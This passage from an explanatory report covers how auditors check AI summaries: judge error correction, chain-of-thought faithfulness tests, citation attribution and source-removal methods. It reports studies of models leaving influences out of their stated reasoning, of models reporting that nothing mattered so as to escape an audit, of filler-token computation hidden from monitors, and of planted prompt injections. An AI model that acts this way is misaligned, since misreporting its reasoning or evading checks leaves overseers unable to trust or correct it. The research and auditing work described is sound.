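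A complete check would also assess whether the cited page is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### How reliable the judges are

Most of these audits depend on an automated judge, and automated judges vary a lot. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five open models with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while the worst disagreed on up to 29%.

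People also make mistakes, especially when they have to give a single verdict on a whole summary. A summary should pass only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people pass summaries in which most sentences are right, and tested this on four collections of human verdicts, using five models to score each sentence. In two collections, the verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the strict rule, whichever model did the scoring. In the other two, the evidence was mixed. An annotator then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged as unsupported in summaries people had passed, and agreed about 61.

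Developers often choose an automated judge because it agrees with human verdicts. If those verdicts are too lenient, the more lenient judge will look better. Asking people about one claim at a time should reduce the problem, though it takes longer.

Even then, people can reasonably disagree about what counts as support, as in the Oscars case. *DeepFact* (2026), a set of test claims from research reports, gives a reason with each verdict so that others can challenge it. The paper attributes most disagreements between its checking agent and the human verdicts in other datasets to differences in how annotators applied the labels.

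An automated judge's explanation isn't good evidence that its verdict is right. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The researchers falsely labelled each summary as written by a language model or an older program, and later revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time, although the summaries stayed the same.

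When the judges had to record their evidence first and could not edit it afterwards, they changed only 5–22% of verdicts. They also recognised most paraphrases as ties, which they had almost never done before. The explanations often changed even when the verdict didn't, but the size of this effect is hard to interpret. On a scale where 0 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated, Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75–0.81, which seems too high for two explanations of the same choice.

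These models compared summaries rather than checking claims, and larger models may be less easily swayed. Still, having the judge copy out the relevant passage before giving a verdict is a sensible precaution in claim checking too. Software can then confirm that the passage is in the source, and a person can read it in a few seconds.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the overall rate can be corrected. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags. Specificity ($Sp$) is the share of supported claims that it passes. If the true share of unsupported claims is $\pi$, the judge will flag a share $p$ of all claims, made up of correct flags and false alarms:

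$$p=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians originally developed for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 11% of claims and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. These values are only illustrative. The estimated true rate is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{0.11+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.06}{0.75}=8\%$$

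Counting claims gives the same result. Out of 10,000 claims, 800 are unsupported, and the judge flags 640 of them. It also flags 460 (5%) of the 9,200 supported claims, for a total of 1,100 flags, or 11% of all claims. About 42% of the flags are false alarms, and the correction improves the total without identifying them.

When most claims have support, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. It would be 11.5% if specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.95, and 1.4% if specificity were 0.90.

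An auditor has to estimate both error rates from claims that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include it. If people labelled $m_1$ unsupported and $m_0$ supported claims, and the judge checked $n$ claims in all, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}}{Se+Sp-1}$$

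With 100 labelled claims of each kind and a very large $n$, the 95% margin of error in the example is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. Checking another 100,000 claims with the same judge would hardly narrow that range. Labelling 400 supported and 50 unsupported claims would reduce the margin to about 3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how many claims of each kind to label.

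The estimate becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct, and only human checks could show how many errors the judge had missed.

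The correction also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on everything it judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, and applied those values to 65,704 pairs. An audit of AI Overviews would need separate values for at least some topics, because a judge comparing old forecasts with updated weather pages will raise many more false alarms than one checking claims about history.

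This formula does not apply directly to the 11.0% from Xu and colleagues. They checked 20 claims from each of the five groups of verdicts, which shows how often each verdict was right but not what share of all unsupported claims the judge identified. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts, including all 60 that found a claim unsupported, and the judge was too generous in the other two. But only 20 of the nearly 83,000 clearly supported verdicts were checked. If one in twenty of those 83,000 claims were actually unsupported, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 15%. The reviewers also saw the same references that the judge had matched to each claim, so they might not have noticed if it had missed a better one.

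### What claim checking misses

Neither precision nor recall would reveal the two evaluations missing from the speed-limit briefing. To detect an omission, an auditor has to start from the evidence and check whether the summary includes it.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored summaries of clinical trials for omissions and selective reporting separately from unsupported claims. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (no problem), selective reporting averaged 2.71 and unsupported claims 1.55. These averages are rough because one person scored only 51 pairs of outputs. Omissions are also easier to check in trial summaries because trial records list the main outcomes a summary ought to cover. A news story has no such list, so someone has to decide what a fair summary would include.

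Counting claims also treats them all as equally important. If the six supported claims in the cycle-lane briefing are street names and dates, and the contradicted one is that collisions fell, a recall of 60% makes the briefing look much better than it is. An auditor could give the main conclusion more weight, but would have to choose the weights before seeing the results. The score also would not reflect whether a briefing spent eight sentences on a small survey and one on a large trial.

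A good briefing draws conclusions that aren't in any single source. After reading five studies, an expert might write that the evidence for 20 mph limits is weaker than it first appears. A judge that looks for a matching passage would probably mark that sentence as unsupported, even if it is the most useful one in the briefing. A system trained only to score well on such checks might list findings and never compare them.

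Readers can also draw a conclusion that the text never states. For example, a summary might read, "Eastmere introduced the limit in 2021. Injuries then fell by 18%." The sources may fully support both sentences, but many readers will conclude that the limit caused the fall. Software that splits the text into claims won't list that conclusion, so no judge will check it.

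## Whether the model's stated reasoning can be trusted

The speed-limit briefing ended with a note that the assistant had prioritized the most rigorous studies. Checking claims against their sources can't test that note, because it describes how the assistant worked. An auditor could have disproved it with a search log. Where no log exists, or the log shows only that the model received every document, an auditor may have only the model's own account as evidence.

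### Four things people call reasoning

| | What it is | In the speed-limit case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The calculations that give each possible next token its probability | A vast set of numbers that nobody reads |
| Chain of thought | The text the model writes before its answer | Perhaps several pages comparing the three documents |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of that text | Perhaps two sentences about looking for strong evidence |
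| Justification | The reasons in the answer itself | The note about rigour |

The model's internal computation produces the chain of thought, the reasoning summary and the answer, which includes the justification. The chain of thought can affect the answer, while the summary only describes the chain. The chain may omit something the computation used, the summary may omit something in the chain, and the justification may give reasons that appear in neither the chain nor the summary.

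A paying customer may see very little of this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in recent freedom of expression cases and to write a legal assessment of each. They tried three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Hidden reasoning (average tokens) | Visible assessment (average tokens) | Empty reasoning summaries |
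|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on legal method | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| A method the model drew from the court's official guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

OpenAI billed for the hidden reasoning tokens even when the summary was empty, so a blank summary didn't mean the model had skipped the reasoning. Raina and colleagues chose not to grade the summaries because they considered them at best a compressed and possibly unfaithful version of a text they couldn't see.

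### What providers show

Developers who use current Claude models never receive the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of November 2026, they can request a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic says summarising prevents misuse. The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no readable reasoning by default. If developers ask the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer instead, it may refuse.

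OpenAI has similar rules. Its *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5 rather than the newer GPT-6 models, says developers can see how many reasoning tokens a request used but not the tokens themselves. They get a summary only if they ask for one, and some must verify their organisation first.

A developer who requests a summary of the model's reasoning may not get one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone apparently from OpenAI's staff called missing summaries "known and expected" for the older o3 model under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Web search is a tool, so this could have affected requests for cited briefings. The same person wrote that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models.

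Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can usually read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies can pass on the full chain of thought from its open-weight models, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts don't offer this.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full chain of thought, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Because outsiders can read only summaries from current Claude models, it is harder for them to repeat the best-known tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful. Most recent tests by outsiders therefore use open-weight models.

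### Planting a hint

The most common test adds something to the question that should not affect the answer, then checks whether it appears in the model's explanation. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues suggested answers to a model, or arranged its worked examples so that the right option followed a pattern. The model's answers changed, but the cause never appeared in its explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that write long chains of thought. The hints that changed a model's answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

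Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts these results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint reported that a Stanford professor favoured that option, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times. The faithfulness rate is then

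$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Young measured it in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, software searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then decided the remaining cases by majority vote. The table shows the rates for seven of the models and for all 12 together.

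| Model | Phrases, then three judges (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 82.6 | 69.7 |

A single faithfulness percentage means little without the rule that produced it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. For the professor hint, the overall rate is 53.9% according to Claude and 97.3% according to the other method. A chain of thought that reads "the professor says B, but let me work it out" mentions the professor but may still omit that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Young didn't have people label any cases, so there is no independent standard for judging which method is more accurate.

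This also makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the 39% from 2025, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. By Claude's count, they acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The lower figure is a concern for anyone who asks a chatbot to reconsider a briefing, since the first draft could shape the revision without any mention in the reasoning.

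Readers usually see only the answer, so *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the chains of thought and the answers separately for words related to each hint. There were 10,506 cases, slightly more than before because the filter was different.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
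| Neither | 11.8% |

In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B never used such a word in its answer, although 93% of its chains contained one. This isn't necessarily concealment, because the prompt asked the model to select an option, which gave it little reason to discuss its influences. The word lists were also crude and included words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by accident in thousands of words of reasoning. Still, the gap is so large that an auditor who reads only the justification will probably miss many influences that the chain would have revealed.

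### Altering or cutting the chain

A chain of thought that mentions every influence could still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test this by changing the chain. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did so with Claude models by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) offers an explanation for that variation. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model still got the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined the result, but if it got a wrong answer, it had probably followed that step.

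The model, Gemma-2-9B, went wrong in 3.9% of continuations on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without tampering was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so the written steps seemed to matter more on tasks the model found harder.

The three sets also differed in the kind of alteration, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems and words in the others. When they changed numbers in hard arithmetic tasks in a follow-up, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as in school maths. Difficulty therefore explains much more of the pattern than the type of alteration does. The exact rates are less certain, because human annotators looked at one group of apparent errors on the hard tasks and thought the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of them.

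The same pattern appeared in a second small model. A third, which had learned from a reasoning model, followed wrong steps less often and showed the pattern more weakly. Today's summarising products mostly use much larger reasoning models, so the pattern could be weaker still in them.

Jia and Mu argue that monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is difficult because the text doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks, and on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The point about hard tasks applies to someone trying to stop a model while it is working. An auditor who reads the reasoning afterwards can still find the step where the error began.

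A chain can also affect the answer in a different way from the one it presents. Suppose the last step cites only the Eastmere study, but the model would have been much less likely to reach its conclusion without an earlier remark about Norwick. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this by mapping which earlier steps each later step needs as support. They then use the model's probabilities to estimate how much it relied on those supporting steps ($D_2$) and how much on everything else it had written ($D_1$). The unfaithful share is

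$$\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}$$

On maths and multi-step questions, this share was higher for the final answer when the model was less certain of it, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. So a right answer is poor evidence that the model reached it in the way it described.

An outsider can't easily run either test on a hosted model, because Liu and colleagues' test requires detailed probabilities and Jia and Mu's requires editing the reasoning chain. With Claude's default settings, a developer gets back an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and Anthropic's servers ignore any text the developer adds to the field.

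### Changing the reason the model gave

When an explanation names a decisive factor, an auditor can change that factor and see whether the answer changes. This requires no access to the chain of thought. If $M(x)$ is the model's answer to an input $x$, the influence of factor $j$ is the probability that replacing it with a random alternative $v$ produces a different answer:

$$\Delta_j=P_v\big(M(x^{\setminus j,v})\neq M(x)\big)$$

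*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a hiring decision. The model must choose between a punctual White man with three years' experience and a Black woman with five years' experience who arrives five minutes late. The job requires punctuality. The model picks the man and rates how much each factor mattered.

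| Factor | Model's rating | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Race, gender and age | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

To score the explanation, Zhang and colleagues average the squared differences between the two columns and subtract the result from 1. Here that gives 0.8, which seems good even though the explanation badly overrated the lateness and underrated the wording. To check whether one particular reason was true, a reader needs the row for that reason rather than the overall score.

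The measured influences in this example are invented. With a real model, an auditor has to estimate each one from repeated trials. If the true influence is 50%, the margin of error is about 57 percentage points after three trials and 10 after a hundred. Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors whose effects depend on each other. If either the Eastmere or the Norwick study alone would have made the assistant favour the speed limit, removing just one won't change the conclusion, so neither will appear to matter.

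Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing some of the factors to test without regard to the model's explanation. Checking only the factors that the model called important saves effort, but they prove that it gives a model rewarded for good scores an incentive to avoid checks by reporting that nothing mattered. The five commercial models they tested followed this incentive when the researchers spelled out the rewards, which doesn't show that models do this in ordinary use. The recommendation is sensible even if they never do. The model named rigour in the speed-limit briefing, so an auditor who tested only rigour would not have tested the cut-off after the third search result.

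### Reasoning that sounds careful

A reader who can't run any of these tests may trust an answer more if its reasoning summary describes doubts and double-checks. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, tested whether such descriptions are a good guide to an answer's reliability. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and publication details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Software then looked for each reference in scholarly databases.

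With high effort, the software could verify 84.8% of references, up from 78.3%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3). The median reasoning summary grew from 74 words to 248. Two models rated the summaries for four signs of care: expressing caution, checking dates, considering whether a reference exists, and checking details such as authors and titles. All four were stronger with high effort.

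Among the 1,000 lists from the same setting, those with more careful-sounding summaries didn't have consistently better references. A cautious summary was therefore no reason to trust one list more than another, or to conclude that the extra checking had improved the references.

The model also had no search tool, so when a summary described checking that a paper existed, the model could only have been relying on what it had learned in training. A reader might well think it had looked the paper up.

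The checking may still have been useful. Obscure subjects may lead a model both to express more doubt and to produce worse references, which could hide the benefit. Mobini and colleagues point to a similar pattern in an earlier study of OpenAI's o3-mini on maths problems, where more effort raised accuracy overall, but longer reasoning went with lower accuracy within each setting. Each summary also covered 20 references, and the researchers scored the roughly 12% of summaries that were missing as showing no care at all. Someone compiling a reading list would do well to choose the higher setting and still look up every reference, since about three in 20 still had no verified match.

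The human rights study found much the same for written justifications. Three senior law students rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had covered each step of the legal analysis. Its assessments scored highest, 4.45 out of 5, when it followed the expert's method. But with that method it predicted 77% of the rulings correctly, exactly what it would have scored by always answering that the state had violated the applicant's rights. Across all the ratings, thoroughness had almost no correlation with a correct prediction (0.08). With only 22 cases and most ratings near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a modest link, but it doesn't support the idea that a thorough legal argument signals a correct prediction.

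### Why an unfaithful chain can still be useful

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it isn't faithful, as Young notes. Baker and colleagues made a similar case the same year. A monitor can work from an imperfect record of the computation as long as the text tends to look different when something is wrong. Researchers call this property monitorability.

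A simple calculation shows how much a chain can tell an auditor. Suppose a hint influences a share $\pi$ of answers, the chain mentions it in a share $f$ of those cases, and the chain never mentions it otherwise. If the chain is silent, the probability that the hint influenced the answer is

$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f)+(1-\pi)}$$

In Young's tests, hints influenced between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. If a chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint influenced the answer falls from $\pi$ = 30% to about 4% for the model with the highest faithfulness rate (89.9%) and to 21% for the one with the lowest (39.7%). Silence is therefore evidence that the hint had no effect, but for some models it is weak. If models often discuss a hint and then reject it, both silence and a mention are weaker evidence of whether the hint had an effect.

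Jia and Mu's findings also support this more hopeful view, because the written steps constrained the answer most on hard tasks, where an auditor most needs to see them. Other researchers have argued that models often cannot solve complex problems without writing out their reasoning.

Models seem most likely to disclose an influence when it involves misconduct. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is encouraging for safety teams looking for models that cheat. But auditors of news summaries more often look for ordinary influences, such as document order or an opinion the user revealed, and a model may leave these out because they seem unremarkable.

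Reasoning summaries may keep some of this value. Mobini and colleagues cite an experiment with five open-weight models in which summaries preserved most of what full chains revealed about whether an answer was correct, provided the judge hadn't seen the original question. When the judge had seen it, the summaries added little. This is only mildly encouraging, because an auditor normally knows the question. A summary that helps someone guess whether an answer is right may also omit what influenced the answer.

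Full reasoning chains are also hard to use. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one. The users complained that the text was long and repetitive, and that they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model kept revising itself. Several looked facts up elsewhere. The researchers built a tool that splits a chain into steps, checks facts on the web and tests the logic with a mathematical solver, and 16 people who tried it found it helpful. The tool can show that a step is false or doesn't follow, but not whether the model used that step to reach its answer.

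### Computation that leaves no words

The hopeful view depends on the model writing out its important reasoning, and it doesn't always do so. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer questions without a chain of thought. In some runs they inserted filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain any information about the solution, yet many models did better with it. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers rose from 71.8% to 81.8%.

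In another test, the model was instructed to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd, so it had to work out whether the product was odd before writing it. Opus 4.5 followed this instruction in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and the filler didn't make its other multiplications less accurate. A reader would have seen only a list of numbers and then the answer.

Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could use this ability to escape monitoring in a realistic case. Filler helped much less than ordinary written reasoning, several models gained nothing, and the tasks were artificial. Some of the benefit also may not come from extra calculation about the question. In one experiment with an open-weight model, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on the question.

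These limits matter less for summaries than for long calculations. A model may need written steps to multiply large numbers, but it probably doesn't need them to prefer one study to another or leave out a caveat. It could make such a decision entirely in its internal computation, leaving no sign of it in the chain of thought.

### From quiz questions to briefings

These studies used multiple-choice questions, arithmetic, reference lists and court rulings. None used a summary of news or policy evidence, so their percentages don't show how often the explanation attached to a briefing is faithful. The methods can be adapted to summaries, but with some new difficulties.

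In a quiz, an answer either switches to the hinted option or doesn't, but two briefings from the same documents will differ in wording even without a hint. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a change, such as a recommendation in favour of the speed limit, and compare many runs. Suppose the council's assistant recommends the limit in 40 of 100 briefings, and in 70 of 100 when the request mentions that the council leader supports it. The remark probably accounts for about 30 of the 70 recommendations, but nobody can tell which 30. If none of the 70 explanations mentions the leader, some must be unfaithful. If 35 of them do, the auditor can't calculate a faithfulness rate as Young did, because there is no way to tell how many of the 30 are among those 35.

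An auditor can cut or edit the chain only with an open-weight model or the provider's help. The result may also depend on the kind of summary. Condensing one clear article is probably easy for a current model, so the written steps may have little effect. Reconciling five conflicting evaluations is harder, and a wrong step there might well lead to a wrong conclusion. This is a guess based on results from small models doing other tasks.

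The most practical test for a council or a newsroom is to change the factor the assistant gives as its reason and see whether its choice changes. If the officer supplies the documents and the assistant's stated reason is that it favoured the most rigorous studies, the officer can swap the descriptions of the methods, so that the weak study appears to have a control group and the strong one doesn't, and leave everything else alone. If the assistant still relies on the same studies over repeated runs, rigour didn't decide its choice. If it switches to the studies that now appear rigorous, the result supports its explanation, but the officer should also shuffle the order of the documents before concluding that rigour was the only reason.

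## Tracing a sentence to the sources and internal steps that caused it

Readers usually assume that a sentence came from the page linked after it. A citation therefore serves as an explanation of where the sentence came from, and it can be unfaithful, like the note about rigour. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" because of its training and then attach a page that happens to agree. A reader who opens the page will see that it supports the claim, but won't learn where the claim came from.

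### Citations added after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved documents.) The paper defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. A claim check tests only whether the document supports the statement.

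If a product writes an answer and then searches for pages that agree with it, those pages can't have caused the answer. Anthropic's citation agent chooses from documents that the research agents had already found, so the documents it cites could have influenced the answer, but a matching passage still may not be the one the model relied on.

A model that writes its own citations ought to do better, so Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained for this kind of work. They gave it questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took short cited phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again.

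| Where the researchers planted the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too broad. That figure is how often the model was misled in the version of the test most likely to mislead it, and ordinary passages don't have stray phrases added to the end. The test also doesn't prove that the model was writing from memory. It might have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and then cited other passages containing the same words. Command R+ wrote each answer without citations before producing a version with them, which may encourage that kind of matching. The model dates from 2024, so current products may do better or worse.

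An officer who supplied the documents can run a simpler check by changing a detail in one of them and generating a new briefing. Suppose the officer changes the fall given in the Eastmere report from 18% to 28%. If the new briefing has 28%, the figure came from the report. If it still has 18%, the figure came from another document or from training. This only works for statements with a detail to change, so it wouldn't help with "the evidence is encouraging".

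### Deleting a source

In a source removal test, software deletes a source from the model's input and measures how much less likely the model is to write the same sentence. Let $s$ be the sentence, $C$ the set of sources, $Q$ the question and $r$ the part of the answer that comes before $s$. The effect of source $d$ is the drop in log-probability:

$$\Delta_d=\log P(s\mid C,Q,r)-\log P(s\mid C\setminus\{d\},Q,r)$$

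A drop of 0.69 means the sentence is half as likely without the source, and a drop of 4.6 means it is a hundredth as likely. The test measures the exact wording, so deleting a source can produce a drop even if the model would still have made the same point in other words.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that led the model to write it. An auditor who checks a cited page may find that it supports the statement, led the model to write it, did both, or did neither.

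| | Deleting the page makes the sentence much less likely | Deleting the page changes little |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the sentence | The citation is faithful | The model may have added the citation afterwards, or another source was enough |
| The page doesn't support the sentence | The model probably misread the page | The link is irrelevant |

When a model misreads a page, a claim check shows only that the resulting sentence lacks support, while a removal test can show the auditor which passage the model misread.

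Deleting one source at a time has the same weakness as changing one factor at a time, because it can miss sources that repeat each other. Suppose the model had three documents when it wrote that injuries in Eastmere fell by 18%: the council's report, a newspaper article based on that report, and a report on Norwick. Deleting either the council's report or the article leaves the probability of the sentence at 80%, but deleting both lowers it to 2%. Deleting the Norwick report makes no difference.

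Deleting any one document therefore changes nothing, but deleting the report and the article together produces a drop of $\ln(0.80/0.02)\approx 3.7$. An auditor who deletes documents only one at a time might wrongly conclude that the model wrote the figure from memory.

With three sources, an auditor could test all eight combinations. With 40 sources there are about a trillion. ContextCite instead makes a limited number of random deletions, each of which removes about half the sources, and fits a simple formula to the results:

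$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}\approx b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_nv_n$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stays in the input and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight $w_i$ is that source's score. The left side uses the log of the odds because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum can fall outside that range. The method pushes small weights to zero, since usually only a few sources matter for any one sentence.

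Without that last adjustment, fitting the formula to all eight combinations in the Eastmere example gives the report and the article weights of about 2.6 each and the Norwick report a weight of 0. The weights identify both sources that single deletions missed, but because the formula adds effects together, it can't show that either source alone is enough.

| Eastmere documents in the input | Actual probability | Probability from the formula |
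|---|---|---|
| Report and article | 80% | 94% |
| Report only | 80% | 52% |
| Article only | 80% | 52% |
| Neither | 2% | 7% |

The weights are a good way to find candidates, but an auditor should confirm the result by deleting the top ones, first separately and then together.

### Cost, accuracy and cheaper versions

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random deletions to score a text of 98 sentences. Deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98. After each deletion, the software feeds the finished answer back into the model and records the probability of each of the answer's sentences. The model therefore doesn't have to write a new answer each time, and one set of deletions can serve for the whole answer.

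The researchers tested ContextCite on two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, one of them made up of news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat deleting one source at a time, and several other methods, at finding sources whose removal made the sentence less likely. In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the input, as someone might on a web page to hijack a chatbot. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Such instructions are easy to find because an instruction that takes over the answer has a much larger effect than one study among many.

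Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the tests that delete one source at a time by testing groups of sources before individual ones, and by using a smaller model as a stand-in. The smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match those of the model that wrote the answer. An outsider who used an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one would mainly learn what the open-weight model relied on.

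*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns from actual deletions how to convert a model's attention weights into attribution scores. These weights control how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes the current one. Attention alone isn't a reliable guide. In the ContextCite tests, it did almost as well as random deletions for one model but badly for the other. The newer method learns the conversion once and then applies it to new texts, but the auditor needs access to the model's internal numbers.

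Many products return only text, so their auditors have to delete documents, generate the briefing again, and count how often the same conclusion appears. To test 40 documents one at a time, with 100 runs without each document and 100 with all of them, an auditor would need 4,100 runs, and the margin of error for each document's effect could still be 14 percentage points.

Random deletions are more efficient here too. In 400 runs that each leave out a random half of the documents, every document is present in about 200 runs and absent from the rest, so the margin of error for each document's effect is at most about 10 points. But if none of the 40 documents had any effect, about two would still exceed that margin by chance, so the auditor should retest the apparent causes. The runs also measure a document's effect when half the others are missing, which may differ from its effect in the real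 briefing. The auditor has to control the input, which isn't possible with a product that does its own searching and can't exclude a page.

### When no source in the input mattered

If deleting the documents, even in groups, has no effect on the sentence, it probably came from the model's training. Researchers could in principle identify the training document responsible in the same way, by removing a candidate, retraining the model, and checking whether the sentence became less likely. Retraining a large model for every deletion would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted their formula partly from earlier work on such estimates.

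The estimates require the weights and the training data, and an auditor of a commercial product usually has neither. Redundancy is also a bigger problem in training data than among 40 documents. A well-known fact may appear on thousands of pages, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing. These methods are more promising for tracing an unusual phrase or a rare error than a well-known claim, such as that lower speeds save lives.

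### Looking inside the model

A removal test can show that the Norwick report mattered, but not what the model did with it. To find that out, researchers inspect activations, the numbers that the model's units calculate as it processes a text. Every token has a long list of them at each layer. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same after training. Recording activations requires access to the weights, so an outsider can use the following methods only with an open-weight model or the provider's help.

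| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | A score for one concept |
| Features | Activations | A list of active concepts and their strengths |
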